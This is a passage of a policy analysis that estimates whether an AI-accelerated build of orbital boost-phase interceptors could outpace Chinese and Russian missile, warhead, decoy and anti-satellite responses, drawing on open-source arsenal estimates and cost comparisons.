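Checking the results could also slow the build. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI automates 99 percent of the work, essential human oversight of the remaining 1 percent will hold back growth. But under the slowest-step formula, that 1 percent still allows a hundredfold speed-up, compared with 2.5-fold for the 40 percent in the opening example. Oversight becomes a serious limit if it grows with output, for instance if an officer has to approve every batch of armed satellites.

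Neither side has estimated how long AI would need to build a constellation of interceptors. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) criticizes the near absence of such estimates for any specific technology. It also treats the rapid breeding of fruit flies, often cited to show that physical things can double within days, as weak evidence about factories. Binder's calculations have a similar gap. According to the forum post that shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), the calculations show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is.

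The delay could also be longer. Brooks, a veteran roboticist, says that technologies that reshaped the world economy took more than 50 years of large-scale use to do so. That is a good reason to doubt that the whole economy will change suddenly, but a government could concentrate its best robots in a few dozen military factories long before such robots were common elsewhere.

### Robots and output in 2026

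Production of humanoid robots is growing very fast from a small base. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. According to the Russian news site Infox.ru (2026), the research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months.

The number of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 is uncertain. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives estimates from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports that a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000. Shipments grew rapidly by every count, and nearly all the robots come from China.

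However, shipments are a poor measure of useful work. Denain and Rivière found that most buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing, since the robots could do little productive work. Liao reported that by August, Chinese manufacturers were putting them on trial factory lines. An explosion requires robots that produce more than they cost, and the trial lines don't yet show that these robots do.

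The robots' abilities were still limited early in the year. Rivière and Denain (2026) found in *Where Autonomy Works* that robots handled warehouse picking reliably, but most assembly work remained in the laboratory. The robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people and seldom managed a task they hadn't trained on. As an exception, the Chinese battery maker CATL claimed that its humanoids plugged connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99 percent reliability. Similar work on wiring and connectors would be useful in a satellite factory. Interceptors also need precise optics and flawless rocket motors, and specialized machines may be better suited than humanoids to making them.

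American productivity figures show no sign of a take-off. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports that output per hour rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would take 33 years to double. Growth this slow doesn't fit a take-off already under way across the economy, but one that had just begun probably wouldn't show up in the figure, because most of the businesses it covers provide services and a few new robot factories would hardly change the average.

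### Signs of a take-off

The first signs should appear in the industries that make machines. Investors would compete for machine tools and construction crews, so Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first. Factories might also hire more people during the boom, so falling factory employment would be a misleading sign to wait for.

Spending on new machinery factories would have to rise sharply. The venture capital firm a16z put American construction spending on them at $3.9 billion a year, compared with more than $600 billion that the largest technology companies were spending on data centers. This probably exaggerates the gap, because the data center figure likely includes chips, while the factory figure covers only construction. Still, the boom of 2026 is mainly in computing, and it may delay an industrial explosion by using up the transformers, electricians and grid connections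 that new factories need.

Robot output offers a more precise test. Denain and Rivière estimate that the current supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, could support about 500,000 humanoids a year. If shipments kept doubling every six months from their late-2026 pace, they would reach that limit in about a year and a half. Growth beyond that limit would show that reducer suppliers were expanding too. The evidence would be stronger still if robots did most of the work in the factories that make robots and reducers, and each new factory opened more quickly than the last.

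Faster growth in electricity generation would confirm the change later. Generation would have to grow by about 19 percent a year to double in four years, as in Binder's projection.

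## Estimating how fast a rival can add missiles, warheads and decoys

A rival can build missiles while the defender builds satellites. China's buildup is the best record of how fast this can happen, because since 2020 the country has carried out the largest expansion in its nuclear history. Its numbers of silos, missiles and warheads have grown at very different rates, and how much each increase hurts the defender depends on where in flight the defense tries to intercept the attack.

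### China's warheads by year

The Pentagon reports to Congress each year on China's forces. The main outside estimates come from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which studies nuclear arsenals using satellite images and other open sources, and from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

| Year | Pentagon's annual report | Outside estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | – | 290 |
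| 2020 | Low 200s | – |
| 2021 | Up to 700 by 2027 and 1,000 by 2030 (projection) | – |
| 2022 | Over 400 | Over 350 |
| 2023 | Over 500 | – |
| 2024 | Over 600 | 500 |
| 2025 | Low 600s | 600 |
| 2026 | Not yet published | 620 |

The 2019 figure comes from *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026). Popular Science's *A snapshot of the world's nuclear weapons* compares the two estimates for 2022. The later outside figures come from the FAS surveys *Chinese nuclear weapons 2024* (Kristensen and colleagues, 2024), *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

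According to outside estimates, China added about 47 warheads a year between 2019 and 2026. The Pentagon's figures imply about 100 a year between its 2020 and 2024 reports, though some of that rise may correct an estimate that started too low. Growth then slowed. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, noted that the Pentagon's December 2025 report put the stockpile in the low 600s through 2024. SIPRI's estimate rose by only 20 during 2025. The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To reach 1,000 by the end of 2030, China would have to add about 76 a year, nearly four times as many as in 2025.

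Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda lead the FAS estimates and also wrote SIPRI's chapter, *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), so FAS and SIPRI are not separate checks on the Pentagon. The FAS figure also partly depends on the Pentagon's. Kristensen and colleagues can match a total above 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 to new silos, and they have not seen missiles being loaded there on a large scale.

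American forecasts of China's arsenal have often been too high. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, more than twice the Pentagon's count for that year. The Pentagon has also stopped repeating its 2022 projection of 1,500 by 2035. But *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command as expecting China to at least triple its stockpile by 2035, which would mean about 1,800 warheads.

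### Silos were quick to build and slow to fill

China built silos much faster than it added warheads.

| Field | Silos | Work began | Researchers revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | 120 | March 2020 | June 30, 2021 |
| Hami | 110 | March 2021 | July 26, 2021 |
| Yulin | 90 | Before August 2021 | August 12, 2021 |

By the end of 2022, China had removed the inflatable domes that covered the construction sites of 320 missile silos, which suggests that the most sensitive work was over less than three years after construction began. That is a rate of about 110 silos a year. *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (Anchorage Daily News, 2021) reported the discovery of the Yumen field. Its discoverers gave the starting date on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2021), and the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* gives the dates for the other fields.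 Individual silos took less time. ROLES, a research group at the University of Tokyo, studied radar images of the Hami field from the winter of 2021–22 and inferred that 35 of its 110 silos were already complete, about ten months after work began there.

Filling the silos has taken longer. The Pentagon's December 2025 report says China had probably loaded more than 100 of them. SIPRI's 2026 press release, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, says "hundreds", but SIPRI's chapter repeats the Pentagon's figure, which is better supported. If loading began when the domes came off and the Pentagon's count describes the end of 2025, China loaded about 35 missiles a year. If the count describes the end of 2024, the rate was about 50. At those rates, China would fill the remaining 220 silos between 2029 and 2032.

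Missile production probably limits this pace. The Pentagon counts 550 Chinese launchers for intercontinental missiles but only 400 missiles, and in its latest report the number of launchers rose by 50 while the number of missiles stayed the same. But production could speed up. Kristensen and colleagues cite a CNN investigation that found China had enlarged sites connected to missile production and its rocket force by 21 million square feet since early 2020. China has also shown it can make shorter-range missiles quickly. The number of launchers for its DF-26, which has a range of about 4,000 kilometers, grew from 18 in 2018 to 300 in 2025.

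Zhang dates the decision on the size of the new force to 2015–16, so China took nearly a decade from that decision to load its first hundred silos. At that pace, a rival starting from nothing would finish after some of the faster AI-assisted builds estimated earlier. But China now has the designs, the factories and more than 200 empty silos.

### Did missile defense cause the build-up?

Golden Dome can't have prompted China's silo construction, which began almost five years before President Trump ordered the program, but older American defenses may have. Zhang, who draws on Chinese-language sources, argues that the main motive was fear that China's forces could not survive an American first strike and then get past missile defenses. The researchers who discovered the Yumen silo field gave a similar explanation.

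The timing is a problem for this view. According to a 2021 Carnegie Endowment commentary, Chinese experts had worried about American missile defense for decades, while the country's leaders put other priorities first. Such a long-standing worry can't by itself explain a sudden expansion. Tong Zhao, a specialist on China's nuclear policy, thinks Chinese leaders came to believe that looking weak invited American assertiveness, according to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*. Zhang explains the timing by arguing that China had built its old force against the Soviet Union, and that after 2011 its leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary. Kristensen and colleagues doubt there was a single cause and also cite prestige, faster readiness and the improving Russian and Indian arsenals.

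If missile defense was the main cause of China's buildup, a large constellation would make China build more. Zhang expects the size of China's force to depend heavily on what Washington deploys. If rivalry and status matter more, China may keep building regardless of what the United States does in orbit. In either case, a constellation sized for today's 320 silos would probably be too small.

### Missiles, warheads and objects

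A boost-phase interceptor destroys a missile along with its warheads and decoys, so the defender has to count the missiles that can launch together. If a rival adds one missile at Hami, the defender needs about 250 more satellites by the earlier estimate, but it needs none if the rival adds a second warhead to a missile already there.

Extra warheads still matter if some missiles get through, because each of those then does more damage. They also burden a midcourse defense, which has to deal with

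objects in midcourse = M × ℓ × (w + k)

where M is the number of missiles launched, ℓ is the share that escapes the boost-phase defense, and each missile releases w warheads and k decoys. If 20 percent of Hami's 110 missiles escape and each releases one warhead and ten balloons, the midcourse defense faces 242 objects. With three warheads on each missile it faces 286. Doubling the balloons instead raises the number to 462, and balloons need no plutonium.

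China's new missile silo fields are well suited to countering boost-phase interceptors. Kristensen and colleagues expect that filling them with single-warhead missiles would raise the number of warheads on China's intercontinental missiles from just over 400 to about 600. China could have deployed the same number of warheads on a third as many missiles, with three warheads on each, but the defender would then have needed far fewer satellites.

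The number of satellites a defender needs also depends on where the silos are. The 41,000 satellites that could cover Hami and Yumen together would also pass over Yulin, about 1,000 kilometers from Yumen, and could defend against its 90 missiles at the same time. By the same formula, China could add roughly 50 silos at Yulin before the defender needed more satellites. If China had instead put all 320 silos at Hami, the defender would need about 79,000 satellites.

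### Quick ways to add missiles and warheads

A rival can use this effect without building new silos by driving mobile launchers close to its existing ones. China has about 28 launchers for the DF-41, a road-mobile missile. Moving all of them to Hami would raise the number of satellites needed there by about 7,000, assuming their missiles burn as long as those in the silos. The move might take days or weeks, but it would also make the launchers easier for an attacker to find. Packing the silos closer together would gain little. Even shrinking the whole field to a point would raise the number of satellites by only 8 percent, and one attacking warhead could destroy many closely packed silos.

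Stein and colleagues describe another use for mobile launchers. Silos fire first to use up the interceptors overhead, and then mobile launchers farther along the satellites' path fire through the gap. A defender could reduce this risk by spreading the satellites over many orbits.

A rival could also build unarmed decoy missiles, which need a rocket motor that looks real to an infrared sensor but no warhead, heat shield or precise guidance. Each decoy launched in a salvo from Hami would force the defender to add 250 satellites, just as a real missile would. The defender could wait until 75 seconds after launch to identify the rockets, but that delay alone would raise the number of satellites needed for Hami from 27,000 to 51,000. Waiting would therefore save satellites only if China had more than about 100 decoys there, and it would not identify decoys built with the same motors as the real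 missiles.

Decoys could also deplete the constellation in peacetime. Stein and colleagues imagine China regularly launching research rockets whose plumes resemble that of a DF-31 missile, so that an automated defense wastes interceptors on them. A defender could program the satellites not to fire in peacetime, but would then have to judge correctly when peacetime had ended.

Russia's quickest option is to put more warheads on missiles it already has. Until February 5, 2026, the New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. To stay within that limit, Russia probably loaded many missiles with fewer warheads than they can carry. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to those on submarines. The Insider calculates that putting two more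 warheads on half of Russia's deployed missiles would add over 500.

How quickly Russia could deploy more warheads depends on the weapon. According to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), it could arm its bombers within hours or days, but fully loading its submarines could take months and changing all its land-based missiles could take several years. Together these steps could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 percent, from about 1,800 to 2,900. Russia has indicated that it will keep to the expired treaty's limits for now. President Putin offered to do so for one year after the treaty expired, but the United States rejected the offer.

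None of these extra warheads would require the defense to add another satellite. But if Russia put 400 more warheads on its land-based missiles, each missile that got through would carry about 45 percent more warheads on average. To keep the damage the same, a defense that had let 10 percent of the missiles through could let through only 7 percent.

### What slows the rival

Corruption has probably slowed China down somewhat. In early 2024, US intelligence reported that some silo lids did not open properly. That spring, Kristensen and colleagues saw covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, and they think the covers hid repairs. China's leaders had already replaced the rocket force's two top officials in July 2023. The corruption investigations may disrupt the force for a while, but the Pentagon thinks the repairs left more silos ready for use.

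China also stores most of its warheads separately from its missiles. It could mount them during a crisis, but a surprise attack might come before it did. China is therefore building an early-warning system meant to let it launch before attacking warheads arrive. According to the Pentagon report that Korda summarizes, China's satellites can detect a launch within 90 seconds and alert a command center within three to four minutes. In December 2024, China practiced firing several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, the kind of attack that an orbital defense needs the most satellites to stop.

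Plutonium limits warheads more than it limits missiles. In 2023, outside experts estimated that China had about 2.9 tons of plutonium for weapons, enough for roughly 1,000 warheads at about 2.9 kilograms each. China stopped making weapon-grade plutonium decades ago, but it is building two fast-breeder reactors, which it says are for civilian use. By some estimates, they could produce over 330 kilograms a year, enough for about 110 warheads. The first reactor was still being tested in early 2025, and other countries have had serious trouble with this type of reactor. Zhang considers fissile material a weaker limit than many assume. The plutonium limit hardly affects China's ability to counter boost-phase interceptors, because China already has enough warheads to put one in each of its 320 silos.

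Russia has more trouble building new missiles than finding warheads for them. Kristensen and Korda report that its heavy Sarmat missile is more than eight years late and has failed more tests than it has passed, although a test in May 2026 succeeded. They attribute Russia's delays to sanctions, poor industrial performance and the war in Ukraine.

### Nitze's test

The Reagan administration's condition on cost came from Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser, who proposed in 1985 that adding to a defense should cost less than adding the offense needed to overcome it. Otherwise, a rival can offset each addition for less money and has a strong incentive to do so.

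Canavan and Teller argued in 1990 that adding Brilliant Pebbles interceptors would cost less than adding the Soviet missiles they were meant to stop. They assumed that an interceptor had 600 seconds to reach its target, which implied about 11 interceptors in orbit for each SS-18 missile. At the designer's claimed price of $1.1 million to $1.4 million each, those 11 would have cost $12 million to $15 million, which could well have been less than the price of a missile with ten warheads. But the SS-18's real burn time was shorter, so the defender would have needed about 74 interceptors per missile, at a cost of $81 million to $104 million.

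China does not publish the cost of its silo missiles. Sentinel, the planned replacement for the missiles in American silos, gives a very high upper figure. The Pentagon's 2024 estimate of about $141 billion works out to roughly $310 million for each of 450 silos, after what Kristensen and Korda describe as an 81 percent overrun. The table therefore compares an assumed price of $20 million to $300 million per missile, including the silo, with the cost of 250 satellites. The satellite cost includes launch at the CBO's $500 per kilogram and assumes that the defender buys four sets over 20 years. Stein and colleagues derive the $12 million price from Booz Allen's budget.

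| Price of one satellite | First 250 satellites | Four sets over 20 years | Compared with a $300 million missile | Compared with a $20 million missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $22 million (CBO) | $5.6 billion | $22 billion | 75 times | 1,100 times |
| $12 million (Booz Allen) | $3.1 billion | $12 billion | 41 times | 620 times |
| $1.3 million (Stein and colleagues' best case) | $410 million | $1.7 billion | 6 times | 80 times |
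| $100,000 (Pimpale's example) | $110 million | $450 million | 1.5 times | 23 times |

Over 20 years, the defense fails the test in every case. It would fail even if the satellites were free, because launching 1,000 of them would cost about $350 million, more than the most expensive missile in the table. Counting the missile's running costs, which the table leaves out, would narrow the gap, but taking a second shot at each missile would double the defender's cost.

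The defender passes the test in one case: if satellites cost $100,000 each and the missile costs $300 million, the first set of satellites is cheaper than the missile. This could matter to a state that wanted coverage only briefly, to accompany a first strike. A state much richer than its rival might also pay for a defense that fails the test, especially against a country with few missiles, such as North Korea.

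Against China, satellite production would be a problem even with unlimited money. A factory making 2,000 satellites a year can sustain 10,000 in orbit, which would be enough to defend against about 40 missiles at Hami. China has loaded more than twice that many missiles into its new silos in about three years.

An industrial explosion would change this, because adding missiles at a steady rate would only delay a defender whose output kept doubling. In the earlier example, where output doubles every year, the defender would have the 27,000 satellites for Hami in 3.4 years. If China added 50 missiles a year there in the meantime, the defender would need about five years to catch up. If China added 110 a year, about as fast as it dug its silos, the defender would need about six years.

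## Allowing for missiles and routes that avoid boost-phase interception

A rival that adds missiles of an existing type forces the defender to add satellites in proportion. Changing the missiles to shorten the intercept window can do more, because halving the window roughly quadruples the number of satellites needed. Some weapons have no boost phase and avoid the constellation altogether. But most of these responses reduce the rival's payload, cost money or require years of testing, and several are far behind schedule.

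### Faster-burning boosters

Designers of current ICBMs had little reason to shorten the burn, since nobody had interceptors in orbit. In 1990 the American physicist Richard Garwin, replying to Canavan and Teller, estimated that a solid-fuel missile with one warhead could burn out in 100 seconds if it were about 5 percent heavier. A study for the Fletcher Panel, an early commission on the Strategic Defense Initiative, reportedly found that a missile could burn out in 60 seconds by giving up less than 20 percent of its payload. Stein and colleagues, who cite both figures, support Garwin's judgment by noting that he put the burn time of Russia's Topol missile at 180 seconds, and Russian data on a space launcher built from it later showed 186.

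A missile that burns for 100 seconds leaves an interceptor 70 seconds to reach it instead of 160, which raises the requirement at Hami from 27,000 satellites to 130,000. Faster decisions help more here than against missiles that burn longer. Cutting the release time from 30 seconds to 15 would lower the number to about 90,000, while a more realistic 45 seconds would raise it to 200,000.

For a missile whose motors burn for 60 seconds, the formula gives about 570,000 satellites, but even that many would fail. The missile is only 80 to 90 kilometers up when its motors stop, and the satellites orbit at about 300 kilometers. In the 30 seconds available, a 4 km/s interceptor covers at most 120 kilometers, so it could not reach even a missile directly beneath it. Satellites in much lower orbits would be closer, but air drag would soon bring them down.

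Such a short burn ends at 80 to 90 kilometers, where the air is still too thick for light decoys or very accurate aiming. The missile's last stage therefore has to keep working for another 10 to 15 seconds. It is much dimmer by then but still somewhat vulnerable to interception.

Adding missiles would cost the attacker far less than countering them would cost the defender. At the $20 million to $300 million per missile assumed earlier, 110 new missiles for Hami would cost $2 billion to $33 billion. The defender would need about 100,000 more satellites, which would cost more than $2 trillion at the CBO's price. Even if satellites cost $100,000 each, buying and launching them would cost about $46 billion.

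China could get missiles through this defense by replacing only some of those at Hami. A constellation of 27,000 interceptors has 110 close enough to stop Hami's present missiles, but only 23 of those are close enough to stop a missile that finishes its boost in 100 seconds. If China replaced 30 of Hami's 110 missiles with these faster ones and fired the whole field together, at least seven would get through even if every interceptor hit its target. China has recently loaded 35 to 50 missiles a year into its silos, so it could replace 30 in about a year once the new missile was in production.

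Production would take much longer. The 60- and 100-second figures are estimates on paper, and no state is publicly known to have an ICBM that burns out so quickly. A faster-burning missile needs new motors, a structure that can withstand more stress and heat, and then flight tests. Russia has made some progress. Stein and colleagues cite reports that it designed the Topol-M, the Topol's successor, to burn much faster to complicate defenses. Russia finished deploying that missile in 2012, with 78 in service.

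### Releasing the warheads sooner

A defender who misses the booster can still try to hit the post-boost vehicle, which often takes several minutes to release all its warheads. Giving each warhead its own small propulsion unit removes that second chance, because an interceptor that arrives after burnout can destroy only one warhead.

The effect of separate vehicles depends on how much the defender was counting on time after burnout. At Dombarovsky, a Russian field with 34 silos for heavy missiles, the formula gives about 2,600 satellites if a 4 km/s interceptor can strike up to 100 seconds after burnout, and about 5,500 if it must strike before burnout. A defender who had already planned to strike before burnout would need no additional satellites. Separate vehicles would also make no difference at Hami, where analysts expect one warhead per missile.

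The lost time can also make each satellite heavier. For 2,000 evenly spaced satellites with 30 seconds of decision time, Wright calculates that each would have a mass of 745 kilograms if the interceptor can hit the missile as late as 30 seconds after burnout. If it must hit 5 seconds before burnout, the mass rises to 2,490 kilograms.

Separate propulsion units add weight, so the missile carries fewer warheads or lighter ones. Russia tested the arrangement in 2017, and some analysts think China's DF-61, first paraded in 2025, uses it too. Yars-M, the Russian missile that would carry these units, is still not in service nearly a decade after the test, and Kristensen and colleagues expect it to need years more development.

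An attacker has simpler ways to gain part of the benefit. Wright notes that missiles carrying one warhead and some decoys can release them almost immediately after burnout, and that the United States and the Soviet Union studied or developed ways to release warheads while the last stage was still burning. If the target is a large city, several warheads can separate together and scatter around one aim point, which avoids the slow sequence of maneuvers. All these methods sacrifice accuracy or flexibility that matters more for hitting silos than for retaliating against cities.

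Missiles can also swerve while their engines burn, which makes the interceptor use up its steering fuel. Dimming the exhaust plume looks less promising. American early-warning satellites could already track aircraft flying on afterburner in the 1980s, so Stein and colleagues doubt that a dimmer ICBM would escape notice.

### Lower trajectories

An ICBM normally climbs more than 1,000 kilometers above the Earth. On a depressed trajectory it flies lower and flatter, which shortens the flight but reduces its range and subjects it to more heat and stress. The burn time stays about the same, so the defender loses distance rather than time. On a normal path, a three-minute missile burns out at about 200 kilometers, already 100 below the interceptors. If a flatter path puts burnout at 100 kilometers, the interceptors have to dive twice as far, which leaves less of their range for reaching sideways:

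sideways reach = √((vW)² − h²)

Here h is the height difference between the satellites and the missile at burnout. For the missiles at Hami, vW is 640 kilometers, and raising h from 100 to 200 kilometers increases the number of satellites needed by about 8 percent. For a missile that burns for 100 seconds, vW is 280 kilometers, and the same change adds about 70 percent. Lower trajectories therefore require few extra satellites until the rival also has faster boosters.

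A state could fly its existing missiles on flatter paths after writing new guidance programs and running some flight tests. Flatter paths reduce a missile's range, which matters least for submarines because they can move closer to their targets.

### Fractional orbital bombardment

Fractional orbital bombardment means sending a warhead into orbit and bringing it down before it completes a full circuit. The Soviet Union began work on such a weapon in 1962, based on its heavy R-36 missile, and put it into service in 1968. American early-warning radars faced north, toward the shortest route from Soviet silos, but a warhead in orbit could arrive from the south. The Soviet Union deployed 18 of these missiles, which were less accurate than an R-36 on an ordinary path and carried a smaller warhead. In the early 1970s the United States began using satellites to detect missile launches, which removed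 much of the surprise. The SALT II arms control treaty of 1979 banned these weapons. The treaty never came into force, but the Soviet Union retired them by 1983.

China revived the idea in July 2021, when it launched a glide vehicle that flew about 40,000 kilometers, most of the way around the world, and came down in China more than 100 minutes later. News reports said it missed its target by about 40 kilometers. China's foreign ministry described the launch as a test of a reusable spacecraft. In 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that by 2035 China could have 60 fractional orbital weapons and Russia 12.

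These weapons are poorly suited to evading interceptors in orbit because they still have to be launched. A rocket leaving Hami is within reach of the same satellites whether it turns north or south. Reaching orbit takes more speed than reaching another continent, so the rocket must burn longer or carry a lighter payload. Stein and colleagues count the ability to stop Russia's Sarmat missile before it heads south as an advantage of boost-phase defense. Avangard, a Russian glide vehicle, can dodge midcourse defenses, but it is also exposed during boost because it launches on an ordinary ICBM.

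A southern route makes each failure of the orbital defense more serious, because the American interceptors in Alaska and California are positioned to stop attacks from the north and west. They would have much less chance against a southern missile that the satellites had missed. A rival could also disguise a nuclear attack as a space launch, leaving the defender only seconds to decide whether to shoot. Placing warheads in orbit weeks before an attack would avoid wartime interception during launch, but it would violate the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and give the defender time to find and attack them.

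### Weapons without a boost phase to attack

Cruise missiles fly through the atmosphere like pilotless aircraft, far below the height at which interceptor satellites work. Russia's heavy bombers can launch the Kh-102, a nuclear cruise missile, and Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia keeps about 200 warheads at the bombers' bases. Russia has fired many of the non-nuclear version at Ukraine, so its crews have far more combat experience with these missiles than with any ICBM.

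If a first strike destroyed 95 percent of those 200 warheads, ten would remain, and no number of satellites could stop them. But bombers depend on a few large bases, and a surprise attack could destroy almost all of the aircraft. Ukrainian drones destroyed several Russian bombers on the ground in June 2025. Surviving bombers would need hours to come within range, and fighters and ordinary air defenses could then attack both the bombers and their missiles. A disarming defense would therefore need strong air defenses as well as the constellation. Submarines that carry cruise missiles are harder to find in advance and can launch much closer to the coast.

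Burevestnik, one of two weapons Russia is developing specifically to get around missile defenses, is a cruise missile with a nuclear engine and, in principle, almost unlimited range. It has failed nearly a dozen tests, according to Kristensen and colleagues, and an attempt to recover one of the missiles from the sea killed seven people in 2019. Russia announced a 14,000-kilometer flight in October 2025. An analyst has identified a probable launch site with nine pads north of Moscow, but Kristensen and colleagues still described the missile as under development in 2026.

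Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a large warhead across an ocean. Russia said in October 2025 that it had run the torpedo's reactor during a test for the first time, and a few days later it launched a submarine built to carry Poseidon. As far as is publicly known, Poseidon is still in testing. Navies would have to find and stop it, though several of these weapons could be kept out of a war if a single submarine never left port.

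A state could also smuggle a nuclear weapon into its rival's territory by ship or truck. This needs no new missile and leaves nothing for satellites to intercept. However, the government would have to let the weapon out of its usual custody before a war, and its discovery could start one. The weapon would deter the rival only if the rival believed it was there, and revealing it would set off a search. Smuggling is therefore not a dependable way to retaliate, though the possibility of it gives a leader reason to doubt the shield.

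### Sarmat's promised and actual dates

Rivals might not respond quickly, because offensive programs also fall behind schedule. The best recent example is Sarmat, the heavy missile Russia is building to replace the Soviet-era SS-18. It was originally due to enter service in 2018, and *Sarmat Missile Held Back By Repeated Delays Despite Kremlin Boasts* (Hancock, 2026) lists the official dates that followed.

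| Date promised or claimed for service | State of the program |
|---|---|
| 2018 | No full flight test |
| End of 2022 | One successful flight, in April 2022 |
| September 2023, when officials declared it ready | Another test had failed in February |
| End of 2026 | A second successful flight, in May 2026, after failures in 2024 and 2025 |

The 2024 failure badly damaged the test silo. Liang (2026), in *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile*, counts at least three failed attempts between the two successes. Hancock describes leaked documents that show Russian manufacturers and agencies cutting corners.

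Russia's Sarmat missile may now be entering service. *Satellite photos reveal Russia's "Satan II" nuke may have entered service* (Shoaib, 2026) reports on an International Institute for Strategic Studies analysis of images taken in June. Vehicles and a crane around a silo at Uzhur, in Siberia, suggest that crews had loaded a Sarmat and perhaps its warheads, although the missile is not visible. Russia has previously waited for three successful tests before putting an ICBM into service, and nobody outside Russia has confirmed a third for the Sarmat.

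Work on Russia's Sarmat missile began around 2010 and should have taken about eight years, but it has taken at least sixteen. If a rival promised a fast-burning missile in five years and also took twice as long as planned, it would need ten. Preparing for a new missile can also weaken a force temporarily. By March 2026, Russia had emptied the six silos of one SS-18 regiment to refit them, and Kristensen and colleagues had seen no Sarmats in those silos.

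The rest of Russia's record does not suggest a quick change either. Russia had about 150 Yars missiles, its main solid-fuel type, in late 2020 and about 207 in March 2026, an increase of about 11 a year. At that pace, replacing all of its roughly 324 ICBMs would take about three decades. Kedr, the intended successor to Yars, is due by 2030, but the commander of the missile forces did not mention it in his annual interviews in 2024 or 2025.

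However, Sarmat may be too pessimistic a guide to how quickly a rival could field a new missile. Russia still had about 40 SS-18s and was fighting a costly war. A government that feared losing its whole deterrent would probably give a new missile higher priority, and China's silo construction shows how fast a state with more industry can build.

An unreliable missile can also deter. The Sarmat has succeeded in only two of five tests, but if 40 percent of the 46 that Russia is expected to deploy worked, about 18 would fly, each with up to ten warheads. Interceptors that worked 40 percent of the time would be useless for a disarming defense unless the defender could fire many at each missile.

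According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, Sarmat was also designed with a shorter boost phase to complicate interception by systems such as Golden Dome. Russia has not released footage of a full burn, so outsiders cannot check how much shorter it is. If Sarmat burns for 200 seconds instead of the 245 that Stein and colleagues assume, the number of satellites needed for the Dombarovsky field rises from about 5,500 to 8,500.

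### How soon each response could arrive

The next table gives rough estimates of how long a state that already builds ICBMs would take to go from the decision to the first weapons in service. The low end of each range assumes the urgency of Polaris, which took four years, and the high end allows for delays closer to Sarmat's. Rank 1 marks the largest effect on the constellation.

If a rival waited for the defender to start, these times would often be too long. On the most optimistic AI-assisted schedule, the CBO's 7,800 satellites took 4.5 years to complete, and most new missiles would not be ready by then. Without AI, the same constellation took about 11 years, long enough for several of the missiles to be ready. But Russia and China have been working on some of these responses for years, and the 27,000 satellites for Hami would take longer to build than 7,800.

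| Response | Years to field | Rank by effect | Effect on satellites needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missiles on existing bombers | Already in service | 1 | No number is enough |
| Lower trajectories for existing missiles | 1–3 | 4 | About 8% more at Hami, or 70% more if the missiles also burn for 100 seconds |
| Fractional orbital bombardment | 4–6 | 5 | Little or none |
| 100-second boosters | 5–10 | 2 | Nearly five times as many at Hami |
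| Separate post-boost vehicles | 5 to more than 10 | 3 | Up to twice as many at Dombarovsky, none at Hami |
| 60-second boosters | 6–12 | 1 | No number is enough at an altitude of 300 km |
| Burevestnik and Poseidon | More than 10 | 1 | No number is enough |
| Smuggled weapons | Unknown | 1 | No number is enough |

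## Allowing for attacks on the constellation itself

A rival can also attack the satellites instead of changing its missiles. Anti-satellite weapons disable satellites from the ground or from orbit, and China and Russia have both tested missiles that can do this. Interceptor satellites are unusually exposed because they have to fly low, on predictable paths, over the country whose missiles they threaten.

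A rival that attacks the satellites as part of a nuclear exchange needs to open only a temporary gap above its missiles. In a war of attrition, which could happen without any missile launch, the rival tries to destroy satellites faster than the defender can replace them. Thousands of satellites protect the defender much better against attrition than against a temporary gap.

### Opening a gap

Only about 110 of the 27,000 satellites that would cover the Hami silo field would be within reach of it at any moment. If China destroyed those 110 just before launching, the others would be too far away to help. Destroying one would help China as much as adding a missile at Hami, since the defender would need about 250 more satellites to make up for either. But the American Physical Society estimates that the gap would last only about 200 seconds, so China would have to launch its missiles almost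 together.

Starlink is therefore a misleading comparison. *The U.S.-China Military Balance in Space* (Burdette, 2025) argues that large constellations are much harder to defeat than single satellites because they keep working as they lose satellites. Trevithick (2026), in *New Anti-Satellite Weapons Now Officially A Top U.S. Priority*, reports that Lieutenant General Rick Zellmann, deputy commander of US Space Command, made a similar point in August 2026 when he invited adversaries to try shooting down 10,000 satellites one by one. A communications network can route a message around a missing satellite, but if a constellation has only one interceptor within reach of each missile, every interceptor lost over the silo field lets a missile through.

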